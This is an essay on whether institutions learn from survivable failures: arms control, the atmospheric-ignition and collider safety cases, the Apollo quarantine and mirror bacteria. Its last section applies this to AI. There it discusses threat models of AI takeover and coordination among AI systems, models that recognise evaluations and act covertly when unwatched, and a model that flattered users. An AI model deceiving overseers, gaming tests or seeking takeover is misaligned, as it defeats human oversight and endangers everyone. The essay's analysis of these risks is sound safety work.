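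The governments that restrained nuclear testing had much less success with biological weapons, which are easier to make and hide. Many of them agreed to ban these weapons in 1972, but a laboratory can grow deadly bacteria with ordinary equipment, and the treaty had no system of inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government did not admit a military cause until 1992.

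Even the nuclear controls had gaps. South Africa secretly built six bombs before dismantling them, and the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan sold enrichment equipment to several countries. The success of these controls is evidence that governments can restrain one another when a weapon requires scarce materials and its tests can be detected. It gives much less reason to expect success with a dangerous technology that is cheap, easy to copy or easy to hide.

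### Learning to learn

A defender of institutions can reply that institutions learn more than the details of each hazard. The anthropologist Gregory Bateson argued that because errors are harmful, animals and people also form habits that help them solve classes of problems. He called this "deutero-learning", or learning to learn. James Burton's *Thinking with Whitehead about Existential Risk* applies the idea to dangers that could end humanity.

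An experiment that the psychologist Harry Harlow reported in 1949 shows both the strength and the limit of such habits. Harlow gave monkeys more than 300 puzzles, each with a new pair of objects, one of which hid food. The monkeys needed many attempts to solve the early puzzles, but by the end they were right on the second attempt about 97 percent of the time. On the first attempt they could still only guess, because nothing about a new pair showed where the food was.

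People can sometimes avoid even the first error by reasoning about a danger or testing it on a small scale. An institution used to handling hazards might acquire other general habits, such as inviting outside inspectors, protecting people who report mistakes, and requiring those who want to go ahead with a project to show that it is safe. These habits could outlast the hazard that prompted them.

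Burton thinks existential risks require the benefits of learning to learn without the trial and error that normally produces them. That may be too pessimistic, because people could have acquired these habits of learning from lesser hazards. But he also cites Bateson's warning that habits save effort partly because people stop examining them. NASA's reviews after Challenger were supposed to make caution a habit, but managers came to believe the shuttle was safe partly because there were so many reviews.

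There is little evidence on whether caution learned in one field helps in another. The clearest case involves two closely related fields, naval and civilian nuclear power. Eugene Wilkinson, the first president of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), had commanded the US Navy's first nuclear submarine, and he took many of the Navy's standards to civilian plants. After an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people in 2010, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill called on the oil industry to transform its safety culture and proposed INPO as a model.

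Oil & Gas Journal found the idea of following the nuclear industry's example intriguing but listed reasons it might not fit. Oil companies are more numerous than nuclear ones, their rigs move, their methods vary more, and they worry about sharing secrets and breaking competition law. National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) also noted a resemblance to the nuclear industry's earlier task, along with significant differences. Oil companies did set up a safety centre in 2011, but within their own trade association. Morse's *BP Deepwater Horizon* summarised the commission's findings for British railways and asked what they could learn. These examples show people trying to borrow habits of caution, but not that the borrowing prevented accidents, which would be hard to establish when major accidents are so rare.

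Surgery has better data because operations are common. Surgeons borrowed the checklist from aviation, and in a 2009 study of eight hospitals around the world, deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent of patients after staff began using one. In a 2014 study of 101 hospitals in Ontario, where the government had pressed hospitals to adopt checklists, deaths fell from 0.71 to 0.65 percent, a difference small enough to be chance. One possible reason for the different results is that staff in the first study had chosen to change how they worked, while many in Ontario may only have filled in a form.

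Even within one industry, newcomers don't always adopt habits of caution. Camacho reports that only one of nine companies in a US government programme for new types of reactor has joined INPO's programme for suppliers, though others have said they may. Most of the firms now planning American reactors have never built one and did not live through the accident that persuaded the older companies to inspect each other.

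## Cases in which human extinction was the feared outcome

People in charge have several times had to treat human extinction as a possible result of their own plans. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists asked whether the explosion could set fire to the air. Others later asked whether a particle collider could destroy the planet. NASA prepared for deadly microbes from the Moon, and since 2024 biologists have urged one another not to build a new kind of bacterium. These cases may help show whether caution learned from crashes and reactor accidents also works where it would matter most, against hazards where a single accident could kill everyone, although sceptics say nobody can check this because humanity has never faced an extinction-level hazard.

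Astronomers who survey asteroids know the hazard is real, but in these four cases nobody knew at first whether the danger existed or could safely find out by trying.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested to colleagues in Berkeley that an atomic bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. The energy released could heat the surrounding air and make more nitrogen fuse, until the whole atmosphere had burned. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the meeting, took the problem to Arthur Compton, the physicist who ran the bomb project's work in Chicago. Hans Bethe, another physicist, soon found fault with Teller's assumptions. In a 1991 interview quoted by a Physics Forums user, Bethe recalled that Teller later gave the problem to Emil Konopinski at the Los Alamos laboratory.

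The best-known version of the calculation is report LA-602, which Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote in 1946, a year after the test. They compared the energy that fusion would add to a patch of very hot air with the energy the patch would lose as radiation. The fire could spread only if the gains exceeded the losses. Even when they assumed that nitrogen was far more reactive than they had reason to expect, the losses were larger at every temperature.

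The physicists were worried that the margin shrank as the air got hotter, until energy losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. But only a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres, far larger than any then planned, could heat the air that much. Even then, according to the summary reprinted in Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, another form of energy loss would make a chain reaction in air "impossible".

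The body of LA-602 is more guarded. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the physicist Adrian Kent points out that Konopinski and his co-authors allowed for a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way. They thought further work highly desirable because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

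They gave no figure for the risk. The famous figure of three in a million comes from an interview with Compton that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959. By her account, Compton had decided to stop the project if the chance of global catastrophe was greater than that, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent cannot see how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a number. When he asked about it in 2000, Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". As far as Kent knows, Compton never corrected Buck's account, so he probably did give her the figure.

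Even if the figure had no basis as an estimate, it may reflect how much risk Compton was willing to accept. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting future generations. Compton may have thought this acceptable in a race against Nazi Germany, but Germany had surrendered two months before the test.

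Oppenheimer and General Leslie Groves, the army officer who ran the project, went ahead with the test on 16 July 1945. Only members of the same secret project had checked the calculations, although one of them was Teller, who had first raised the fear that the bomb would set the air on fire. The check took a few physicists some time and did not delay the test. The hazard was not real. In 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a bomb roughly 2,000 times as powerful as the first, and the air did not catch fire.

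### When a safety argument may be wrong

A proof that something is safe protects people only if the proof is correct. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula that allows for mistakes:

total risk = (risk if the safety argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (risk if it is flawed × chance that it is flawed)

Suppose experts calculate that an experiment has a one in a billion chance of killing everyone. Their argument looks solid, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious flaw, in which case the risk would be 1 in 1,000. The two parts of the formula are then:

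- argument sound: 1/1,000,000,000 × 999/1,000 = about one in a billion
- argument flawed: 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = one in a million

The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the experts' figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake, so lowering the experts' figure would hardly change the total.

A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Physicists may make fewer errors than medical researchers, but many flawed papers are never retracted.

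The other number, the risk if the argument is flawed, is much harder to defend, because a mistake in a proof that the air cannot burn doesn't make the air flammable. If this risk were also one in a billion, the total would stay at one in a billion. Ord and colleagues accept that people have very little idea what value to use. They don't think their method gives a reason against dropping a pencil, because nobody has described how that could end the world, and *not* dropping it seems just as likely to. The formula is therefore most useful when physicists have described a specific way disaster could happen and are relying on an argument to rule it out.

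Ord and colleagues distinguish errors in the theory, in the model that applies it to a particular case, and in the calculations. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because of an error in the theory, since nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the planet's interior. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 to a calculation error, after one team's software used imperial units and another's expected metric ones.

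Their example of a bad model comes from Los Alamos, the laboratory that produced LA-602. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo in the Marshall Islands. Its designers expected an explosion equal to 4 to 8 million tonnes of TNT, but it reached 15 million. They had assumed that lithium-7, one of the two forms of lithium in the fuel, would contribute nothing, when in fact it supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

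The designers of Castle Bravo were leading experts who understood the basic physics and knew that a mistake could kill people, yet they underestimated the bomb's yield by a factor of between two and four. That error is larger than the smallest safety margin in LA-602, which was 1.6. It shows that even experts can leave the most important reaction out of a high-stakes calculation. It doesn't show that the atmosphere nearly ignited in 1945, because the margin of 1.6 applied only to temperatures that the 1945 bomb could not reach and already included assumptions that exaggerated the danger.

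Managers can also be wrong about how safe their own technology is. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, recalls that NASA's management aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of losing a space shuttle, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. NASA lost two shuttles, Challenger and Columbia, in 135 flights, a rate much closer to the engineers' figure.

### Particle colliders

In 1999, newspapers and letters to magazines raised the fear that a new machine at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), could destroy the Earth. RHIC would smash gold nuclei together at close to the speed of light. Most of the discussion concerned "strangelets", hypothetical lumps of matter containing a type of quark that ordinary atoms lack. If the collisions produced a stable, negatively charged strangelet, it might absorb nearby nuclei and grow until it had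 consumed the planet. Others worried that a collision might create a black hole or shift empty space into a lower-energy state in which no life could exist.

Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, Busza, Jaffe, Sandweiss and Wilczek, to review the danger. A group at CERN, the European physics laboratory, wrote a second assessment. Both groups had theoretical reasons to think that dangerous strangelets could not exist. They also argued from cosmic rays, particles from space that have been striking the Moon and other bodies at enormous energies for billions of years. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets, the Moon would already have been destroyed.

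Kent did not dispute the theoretical arguments, but he objected to the claim that the cosmic-ray evidence was reassuring by itself. The CERN group's main result was that the chance of catastrophe over RHIC's planned ten years was below 1 in 50 million. With 6 billion people alive, a risk at that limit would mean 120 deaths on average, and Kent doubted that any government would have approved an experiment certain to kill 120 people. The first version of the Brookhaven review described limits as weak as 1 in 10,000, equivalent to 600,000 deaths, as leaving "a comfortable margin of error".

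These figures were upper limits, and Kent stressed that the true risk could be zero. But the evidence for the limits was weaker than it looked. The Brookhaven physicists had in effect calculated them by assuming that cosmic rays would have produced an average of one killer strangelet on the Moon during its lifetime. Even then, the Moon would have had a 37 percent chance of surviving. By the 95 percent standard that medical statisticians use, the limits should have been about three times as high.

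The CERN group also claimed that RHIC could run safely for 500 million years. But if the risk were at their own upper limit, one catastrophe would be expected over that period, so their result showed only that a catastrophe was unlikely to happen early in it.

Kent based his estimate of how small the risk should be on British rules for nuclear waste, which required operators to keep reducing a risk until it was below one in a million a year, even if an accident would kill only about five people. Scaled up to the whole of humanity, the same standard allows a risk of about one in a million billion a year. Counting future generations would lower the limit by another factor of 10 million. Some people at Brookhaven and CERN preferred to ask whether the risk was smaller than that of extinction by asteroid, which Kent put at between one in a billion and one in 100 million a year. He replied that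 an unavoidable danger doesn't justify adding an avoidable one. He conceded that a collider's scientific benefits might justify some risk, but said its supporters should then defend the risk openly and not call it negligible.

The leader of the CERN group called it "absurd" to multiply such a small probability by the world's population. After Kent's criticism, the Brookhaven reviewers removed the reassuring descriptions of their limits and said that they would not try to decide what risk was acceptable, though they still thought the theoretical arguments were sufficient. But the US government had relied partly on the first version when it let RHIC proceed, and as far as Kent knew, nobody at Brookhaven asked it to reconsider. In April 2003 Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the original. Kent also mistakenly doubled the review's weakest limit, and didn't correct the figure until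 2015.

The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner complained that the four reviewers had strong motives to see the experiments go ahead. *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008) describes his remedy, a federal board with the power to forbid research that posed an undue risk to human survival. Congress did not create one. The reviewers had the necessary expertise, but the people best able to judge a collider usually want to use it. Kent wanted debates to include experts with no stake in the experiment, and people to agree on an acceptable level of risk before any results came in.

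Ord and colleagues add that the CERN group's argument needed about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent, far larger than the risk the argument was supposed to rule out. They also point out that RHIC had run for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that the safety case ignored the selection of observers. That gap is less serious if Thomas's reply to the anthropic shadow is right. The misleading descriptions of the risk limits were a clearer failure.

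The later debate over CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) produced a better safety case. In 2008 the physicists Giddings and Mangano argued that any black holes it made would not endanger the Earth. Several theories imply that tiny black holes would evaporate at once. One that did not would probably keep any electric charge it had, and the Earth would already have trapped, and survived, charged ones made by cosmic rays. A stable, neutral black hole would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet, or be dangerous enough that those made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

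Using several arguments for safety can greatly reduce the risk from mistakes. If two independent arguments each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both were flawed would be one in a million. If the risk of disaster were 1 in 1,000 when all the arguments were flawed, adding the second argument would reduce the risk from mistakes from one in a million to one in a billion. But the arguments may not be independent. The evidence from cosmic rays also depends on physical theory, so one mistaken belief could undermine several arguments.

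Ord and colleagues still thought the LHC needed more analysis. For illustration, they supposed that society would accept a risk equivalent to 1,000 deaths and that the safety case had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15 percent, and nobody had argued for a figure that low. A lower estimate of the probability of disaster from the same physicists would not help. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano mentioned in a talk a probability below 1 in 10^40. That is effectively zero, so the total risk comes from the possibility that the safety case is flawed.

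Both colliders went ahead, in 2000 and 2008. The reviewers were mostly physicists chosen by the laboratories, and outsiders such as Kent could criticise their work but not stop the machines. The laboratories gave up nothing substantial. What physicists have learned since suggests that these hazards never existed.

### Germs from the Moon

In 1962 the astronomer Carl Sagan warned that astronauts might bring back lunar organisms capable of destroying life on Earth. Most scientists thought the Moon was lifeless, but no politician wanted to be seen taking even a remote risk of extinction, according to Prologue, the magazine of the US National Archives. Officials and scientists who met in 1964 called for quarantining the spacecraft, the rocks and the astronauts, who would be isolated for at least three weeks. Quarantine was meant to delay the spread of any lunar microbes until scientists could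 develop a countermeasure, since the group did not expect any barrier to hold forever.

NASA needed a new building for this, the Lunar Receiving Laboratory in Houston. NASA's *When Biospheres Collide* (2015) describes how members of Congress questioned the plan in 1966. Representative James Fulton asked why NASA would bring possibly harmful material to Houston rather than to an island near the landing site. George Mueller, who ran human spaceflight, replied that the programme had landing sites in two oceans and would need two laboratories. Fulton also argued that meteorites had been hitting the Earth all along, much as the collider physicists would later argue from cosmic rays. Mueller answered that heat would have destroyed any organisms on the way down. If so, the meteorites were too different from samples protected inside a spacecraft to show that the samples were safe.

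Congress concentrated on cost and location. The Senate cut the budget from $9.1 million to $8.1 million, mainly to make NASA watch its spending, so NASA shrank the laboratory and dropped one of its two vacuum systems. Another representative asked whether construction could wait a year. Mueller said this would delay the Moon landing, and admitted that NASA should have recognised the need for the laboratory in 1961 rather than 1964.

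A committee from several government departments and the National Academy of Sciences oversaw the quarantine, but NASA held nine of its 17 seats. In February 1969, five months before the launch of Apollo 11, outside advisers from the regulatory agencies nonetheless judged the laboratory far from ready, according to Apollo Explorer's *Where No Man Has Gone Before*. Equipment was failing, and there were too few technicians and too little training. During a rehearsal in March, containment failed in every part of the laboratory.

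The largest gap in the quarantine was in the Pacific. The original plan was to keep the capsule sealed until it was aboard a ship, but NASA decided that the astronauts might suffocate or drown. Instead, the capsule drew in and released air during its descent, and the crew opened the hatch at sea. They put on protective suits first, but later found seawater inside them. If they had carried lunar microbes, some would probably have escaped before anybody reached Houston.

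The laboratory leaked as well. Gloves tore on the sealed cabinets that held samples, and a steriliser sprayed four people with contaminated liquid. The historian Dagomar Degroot (2023), in *One Small Step for Man, One Giant Leap for Moon Microbes?*, found many such breaches in NASA's records. Scoles, in *Cosmic luck*, reports that Degroot counted 24 workers who were exposed to lunar material in the weeks after the crew came back and had to join the quarantine. NASA kept most of the failures from the public. Under the emergency plans, a seriously ill astronaut would have gone to an ordinary hospital, which would have ended the quarantine when there was most reason to keep it.

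Degroot concludes that the quarantine "looked like a success only because it was not needed". The National Academies' *The Quarantine and Certification of Martian Samples* (2002) offers one explanation for the laxity. Many scientists and technicians were sure the Moon was sterile and knew the capsule had already been open at sea, so they saw little point in strict rules. They were right about the Moon, but staff who are confident that a hazard is imaginary will follow the rules no more carefully when it is real.

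To protect people on Earth from possible lunar life, NASA spent a fair amount of money, quarantined each crew for three weeks, and had technicians grind up some of the valuable lunar rock to test on plants and animals. It would not miss its deadline or put the astronauts at greater risk for that purpose. It ended the quarantine after Apollo 14 in 1971, having found no lunar life.

### Mirror bacteria

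Many of life's molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands, but natural organisms mostly use only one. Chemists can already make some of the opposite forms, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of these opposite forms. Immune systems, viruses and predators recognise their targets largely by shape, so they might be unable to detect or attack such a bacterium.

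In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal Science that mirror bacteria could cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants, and spread through the environment without natural enemies. According to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, the scientists said nobody should create these bacteria, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence showed that the bacteria would not be exceptionally dangerous. They asked funders to refuse such projects but keep supporting work on individual mirror molecules. They thought the first mirror organism was at least a decade away.

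The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that several of the scientists who assessed the risk had regarded making a mirror organism as a long-term goal, and that their own analysis changed their minds. The Brookhaven reviewers, by contrast, had cleared an experiment that their field wanted. The mirror-life scientists' conclusion is more credible because it went against their own ambitions, though it could still be wrong.

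Outside advisers have since disagreed about the warning. According to the news site kz24.news, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board said in 2026 that mirror bacteria could have catastrophic consequences in some scenarios. British government science advisers were less certain, because the reversed molecules that might hide a mirror bacterium from the immune system could also make it harder for the bacterium to infect ordinary cells. Nobody has been able to observe a mirror bacterium, so both assessments rest on theory and on experiments with individual molecules.

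The formula for flawed arguments also applies to arguments that something is dangerous, since those can be mistaken too. If there is only a 1 in 10 chance that the biologists are right, and a mirror bacterium would then have a 1 in 10 chance of causing a global catastrophe, the risk from creating one is at least 1 in 100. These numbers are arbitrary, but the resulting risk is far higher than the figures in the collider debate. A sceptic would have to be extremely confident that the warning was wrong to treat the risk as negligible.

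The Apollo quarantine supports one part of the warning. The Moon had no microbes, but a living organism could have escaped through the torn gloves and leaking equipment. Modern high-security laboratories are better, but people still make mistakes in them. RAND's researchers go further in their July 2026 strategy, which Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* summarises. They argue that the first successful experiment might also be the moment when containment becomes impossible. They see little use in adjusting policy as evidence arrives, because there would be few reliable early warnings. They want the United States to work openly with China, because scientists in many countries have the relevant skills and materials, and a secret programme could start a race.

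Governments had done much less than the scientists by October 2026. RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* notes that there is no established way to decide which research to restrict and which to monitor. Specialists met in Singapore on 28 September, and commentators were calling for a ban on funding and for companies to screen orders for unusual biological components. RBC-Ukraine reported that a US government document mentioned "mirror organisms", which may mean restrictions are coming. The outlet also suggested that Trump and Xi were due to discuss a ban when they met in September, but reported no agreement.

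So far, researchers have given up trying to create mirror life, which they could not have achieved for years, and have kept the parts of the field most likely to produce useful drugs. Stopping would be harder if a laboratory were close to success, or if useful work on mirror molecules supplied the last missing component.

### What an imaginary hazard can test

| Case | Who judged the risk | Outside check | What people gave up | Was the hazard real? |
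|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignition of the air | Physicists on the bomb project | None | Some working time | No |
| Lunar microbes | NASA and an interagency committee | Yes, but NASA kept to its schedule | Money, time and some samples | No |
| Colliders | Physicists, mostly chosen by the laboratories | Critics with no power to stop the experiments | Almost nothing | Almost certainly not |
| Mirror bacteria | Biologists, including some who had hoped to make them | Advisers to the UN and governments | A distant research goal | Unknown |

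Humanity's survival of the first three cases is no evidence that anybody managed them well. If the Moon had no microbes, people on Earth were equally safe with a perfect quarantine, a leaking one or none at all. Survival in the other two cases didn't depend on how well people managed the risk either, so none of the three was a severe test of that management or counts as a success against an extinction-level hazard.

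The procedures can still be judged by what people did, and on this evidence they worked well for raising the alarm. In each case somebody described the danger before the event, and people with authority took it seriously enough to investigate. The procedures worked less well for letting independent critics decide, and those in charge were reluctant to let a safety review interfere with a schedule. At Los Alamos and the colliders, the investigators concluded that it was safe to continue, so nobody learned whether those in charge would have stopped if told it was unsafe. NASA launched on schedule even though it had received unwelcome answers about its quarantine.

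Mirror bacteria could become the first of these cases to involve a real hazard, but it will be hard to tell whether warning against them has worked. Nobody has made one yet, but the scientists who issued the warning estimate that nobody could have done so by now even without it. The absence of mirror bacteria would be evidence that people had chosen not to make them only if making them had become technically possible.

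## Whether survivable AI failures prepare us for a fatal one

Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, so nobody has learned anything from one going wrong. But hundreds of millions of people use AI systems, which fail every day in ways that everyone survives, and researchers study many of these failures. People disagree about how far the lessons transfer to AI systems able to take over the world. If the lessons still hold there, humanity is getting useful practice, but if they don't, the practice may only make people overconfident.

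### The first critical try

The first critical try is the first time an AI system, or a group of them, could take over or kill everyone if it chose to. Before then, a system with bad motives would fail if it tried, but afterwards people are safe only if its motives are already right. A successful takeover would be an irretrievable failure, meaning that no second attempt is possible.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) that any theory of how to survive advanced AI has to be generalised from experiments that don't kill everyone. Researchers therefore have to experiment on systems too weak to defeat humanity, and a weak system that reasons well will infer that it is weak. He compares this to lending somebody ten dollars to find out whether you could trust them with a billion,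 when even a thief might return the ten dollars.

Humanity's survival so far is no evidence about the motives of AI systems that could not have taken over. Humanity would have survived such systems whether their motives were good or bad, so the likelihood ratio is 1, as it was for surviving the Black Death.

### Two space probes and a fortified border

Yudkowsky's historical examples are about serious people who prepared carefully and still failed. NASA's Viking 1 landed on Mars in 1976 and worked for six years. No technician could reach it, so its designers had made it able to receive new software by radio. In November 1982 engineers sent an update to protect the ageing battery, but it overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the lander could no longer receive corrections. In the same way, a plan to retrain or switch off a dangerous AI system is useless if the failure prevents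 anyone from carrying it out.

NASA lost contact with the Mars Observer, launched in 1992 at a cost of $813 million, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight, collected in the pipes and exploded when the engine was about to fire. NASA had experience from earlier probes, had vacuum chambers and understood the physics very well, but no ground test had reproduced 11 months of slow leakage without gravity.

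One reader asked why testing on a replica had not caught the Viking error. Perhaps it could have, in which case the error is more an example of carelessness than of a problem that was hard to foresee. That is still worrying, because people are careless on important projects too. A better objection is that Yudkowsky chose missions that failed. Viking 1 landed successfully on Mars on NASA's first attempt. His examples show that good engineers sometimes fail at something new, but we can't use them to estimate how often.

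His third example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began building in 1929 to stop a sudden German invasion. In May 1940 German tanks came through the Ardennes, a forest that French planners had expected to delay them for days. France signed an armistice within six weeks, with no chance to extend the fortifications.

Several readers corrected this history. One cited the military historian Bret Devereaux, who explains that the Maginot Line was meant to push any attack north into Belgium, where the French army and its allies would meet it. On this account, the fortifications worked as intended, and France lost because its mobile forces were in the wrong place and reacted too slowly. Another replied that French war games had exposed the danger in the Ardennes but the high command dismissed the result. A third called Eben-Emael the hardest part of the line, but it was a Belgian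 fort and not part of the line.

Yudkowsky's main point still holds after the corrections, since France had only one chance to get its whole defence right. But the corrections change the lesson, because a harmless exercise had given the right warning and the French command was unwilling to act on it. Readers also noted that Germany's plan had only one chance, and it succeeded. Having a single try is dangerous, but the odds of success depend on how hard the task is.

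### Getting hard things right the first time

In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that people sometimes get complex technical projects, such as the Moon landing, right on the first try. They do it by practising at lower stakes, in conditions similar enough to be informative. Apollo 9 tested the lunar lander in Earth orbit, and Apollo 10 flew one to within about 15 kilometres of the Moon's surface before Apollo 11 landed.

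Carlsmith also argues that a critical try is not alarming in itself. Anyone who drinks from a new bottle of water makes a critical try, since they could not learn from a deadly poisoning, but bottled water is almost never poisoned. The fear about AI therefore combines the claim that a critical try is coming with the claim that people cannot learn enough beforehand to expect it to go well.

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the work of giving AI systems motives their makers would want), agrees that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but not that nothing before it can teach people anything. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) accuses Yudkowsky of conflating the two claims. Christiano expects researchers to learn a lot from experiments, including small models built to show particular failures. He also doubts that anyone will have to leap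 from weak systems to very powerful ones, because developers train systems continuously as they improve. He expects AI systems to speed up alignment research before they are dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe.

Sam Marks, another AI researcher, added that systems may start trying to deceive people before they are good at it, giving researchers some chances to catch and correct them. A failed takeover attempt could also help, because an AI system that tried too early would also have only one chance to surprise people. But a commenter on the 2026 essay was very sceptical that a failed attempt would lead people to permanently prevent later ones.

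The two sides agree more than their tone suggests. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022, in a passage that Carlsmith quotes, that people can gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems, but he claims it won't be enough. Christiano thinks an abrupt AI takeover is quite possible. He also points out that companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so failures in the market won't force them to solve it in time. He thinks this makes the problem much harder for institutions, though not for scientists.

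### Four kinds of decisive advantage

The number of critical tries depends partly on our choices. Carlsmith ties critical tries to a decisive strategic advantage, roughly an AI's ability to kill or disempower all humans if it tried, and distinguishes four kinds of this advantage.

| Kind of advantage | What it means | How people might avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI system could take over without help from other AI systems | Keep the rest of the world strong compared with any single system |
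| Coordination | A group of AI systems could take over together, and is able to coordinate | Rely less on AI systems to restrain one another, and limit their contact |
| Short-term correlation | Humans would lose power if many systems sought it at about the same time, even without coordinating | Hardest to avoid, because cutting off contact is not enough |
| Long-term correlation | The same, but over a longer period | Notice and correct each case before the next one |

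He thinks people should try to ensure that no single AI system can ever take over. But they may need other powerful systems to do this. For example, a company might use one AI system to defend its computers against another, and then depend on the two not working together. Even systems that never communicate could act at about the same time if a war or natural disaster gave them all the same opportunity.

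Yudkowsky replies that restraining AI systems with other AI systems doesn't remove the critical try, because if the whole arrangement fails, nobody gets to build another. He expects systems far more capable than people to coordinate with each other and reach a bargain that leaves people out. Carlsmith agrees that it would be hard to stop highly capable systems from coordinating, but thinks that doing so could be an important defence against systems only somewhat more capable than people.

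People may also not know when the first critical try is happening, and more critical tries may follow. If each of 100 successive systems had a 1 percent chance of causing an irretrievable failure, humanity would have only a 37 percent chance of surviving them all. One commenter on the 2026 essay observed that the risk per try has to fall quickly for the total risk to stay low. If the risk per try fell from 1/2 to 1/3 to 1/4 and so on, the chance of surviving every try would approach zero, but if it fell from 1/4 to 1/9 to 1/16 and so on, that chance would never drop below one half.

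### How much has to transfer

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay argued that the quarrel must be about a quantity, namely how much of what people learn from weaker systems still applies to dangerous ones, and that neither the essay's stories nor its arguments can settle the amount. A simple formula shows why it matters:

chance of success = *t* × *q* + (1 − *t*) × *r*

Here *t* is the chance that the lessons transfer, *q* is the chance of success if they do, and *r* is the chance of success if they don't. Suppose practice has raised *q* to 99 percent, while *r* is 10 percent. The first critical try then has about a 95 percent chance of success if the lessons are 95 percent likely to transfer, but about a 55 percent chance if they are 50 percent likely to transfer.

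More practice of the same kind would hardly help in the second case. Raising *q* to 99.9 percent would add less than half a percentage point, while raising *t* from 50 to 60 percent would add nine points. Researchers who accept this should spend less effort on making a method work better on today's models and more on finding where it stops working.

Measuring *t* is hard because the dangerous setting does not exist yet. In an online exchange on the same question, Yudkowsky (2016) worried that nobody might be able to test the disagreement before it mattered. Researchers can still measure how well a method transfers from one generation of models to the next. Repeated successful transfers would be some evidence that the method will work on the next generation, but weak evidence that it will work on the first system able to win, because being able to win changes what a system has to gain.

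### When an AI system recognises a test

The ten-dollar analogy can now be tested, because AI models can often tell when somebody is evaluating them. In a 2025 study, Needham and colleagues gave models records of conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the best model would have picked out the test about 83 percent of the time, and the human comparison group about 92 percent. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

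In September 2025, researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, reported that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. They trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly, for instance by hiding information from its users, and the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. The trained model's output also mentioned more often that it might be in a test. The model behaved worse when the researchers made it less likely to identify the situation as a test, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real use.

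A likelihood ratio can measure how much evidence could be lost when an AI system recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a badly motivated system would misbehave in 5 percent of the tests it does not recognise and in none of those it does, while a well-motivated system never misbehaves. Researchers run 100 tests and see no misbehaviour.

| Share of tests the system recognises | Likelihood ratio in favour of good motives |
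|---|---|
| None | about 170 |
| Half | about 13 |
| Nine in ten | about 1.7 |
| All | 1 |

A hundred clean tests are strong evidence of safety if the AI recognises none of them as tests, but provide almost none if it recognises nine in ten. The test report looks the same in both cases.

In 2025 Anthropic suppressed signals inside its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 that seemed to represent the suspicion of being in a test, and some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. The result supports both sides of the debate, because ordinary tests had made the model look better than it was, but researchers could examine its inner workings well enough to find that out. If such tools still worked on a system able to take over, they could reveal its intentions while people could still stop it, making an otherwise fatal failure survivable.

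### AI and the conditions for learning

The histories of aviation, spaceflight, nuclear power and arms control suggested five conditions for learning from failure. Everyday AI failures meet most of these conditions, but an AI takeover may meet few of them.

People can easily see a failure when a system doesn't try to hide it. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, and users noticed within days that it had begun to flatter them absurdly. The company's standard tests had missed the change, although some of its own testers had said the model felt slightly off. Users would see no such signs in a system that behaved well until it was strong enough to defeat humanity.

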